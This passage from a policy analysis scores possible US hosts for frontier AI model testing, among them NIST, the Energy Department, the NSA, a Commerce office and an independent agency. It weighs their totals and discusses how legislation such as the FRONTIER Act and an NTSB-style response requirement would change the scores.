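| NSA | 1: strong on cyber, but foreign developers may refuse | 3: has secret intelligence and cyber specialists | 0: keeps most findings secret | 0: Trump dismissed its director in April 2025 | 0: can set a test threshold but not block a release |
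| Independent agency | 1: would have to negotiate new agreements | 1: would have to build secure facilities | 3: a legal duty to publish | 1: legal limits, which did not stop the dismissals of 2025 | 0: would need a further law |

The totals are 7 for Energy, 6 each for NIST and an independent agency, 5 for a separate Commerce office and 4 for the NSA. A one-point lead means little because each score is a judgement. Counting classified work twice, as someone most concerned about secret weapons knowledge might, would put Energy well ahead, with 10 points against 7 for NIST. Counting publication twice instead would put the independent agency first with 9, ahead of NIST and Energy with 8 each.

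The separate Commerce office scores lower than NIST because it would lose NIST's publishing tradition and gain nothing in return. The office would gain if a new law gave it a large budget, as the Obernolte–Trahan draft proposed, but Congress could give NIST the same money.

No host scores more than 1 for enforcement. The emergency power in the FRONTIER Act would raise both Commerce options to 3, a bigger change than the gap between NIST and Energy. Congress could give the same power to the energy secretary. A duty to publish would also give NIST the same score as the independent agency in that column.

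The arrangement Cantwell and Rounds suggested would combine some of the best scores without moving anyone. NIST would keep the agreements with developers and the public reports, and the Energy Department's laboratories would take on more of the classified tests, much as Biden's 2024 memorandum intended. The weak point would be the handover of results, as it was with the DC-10. A law modelled on the NTSB's could require the commerce secretary to answer each serious finding in writing. It could set a deadline of days, rather than the 90 days the transportation secretary gets, because a developer can release a new model in much less than 90 days.
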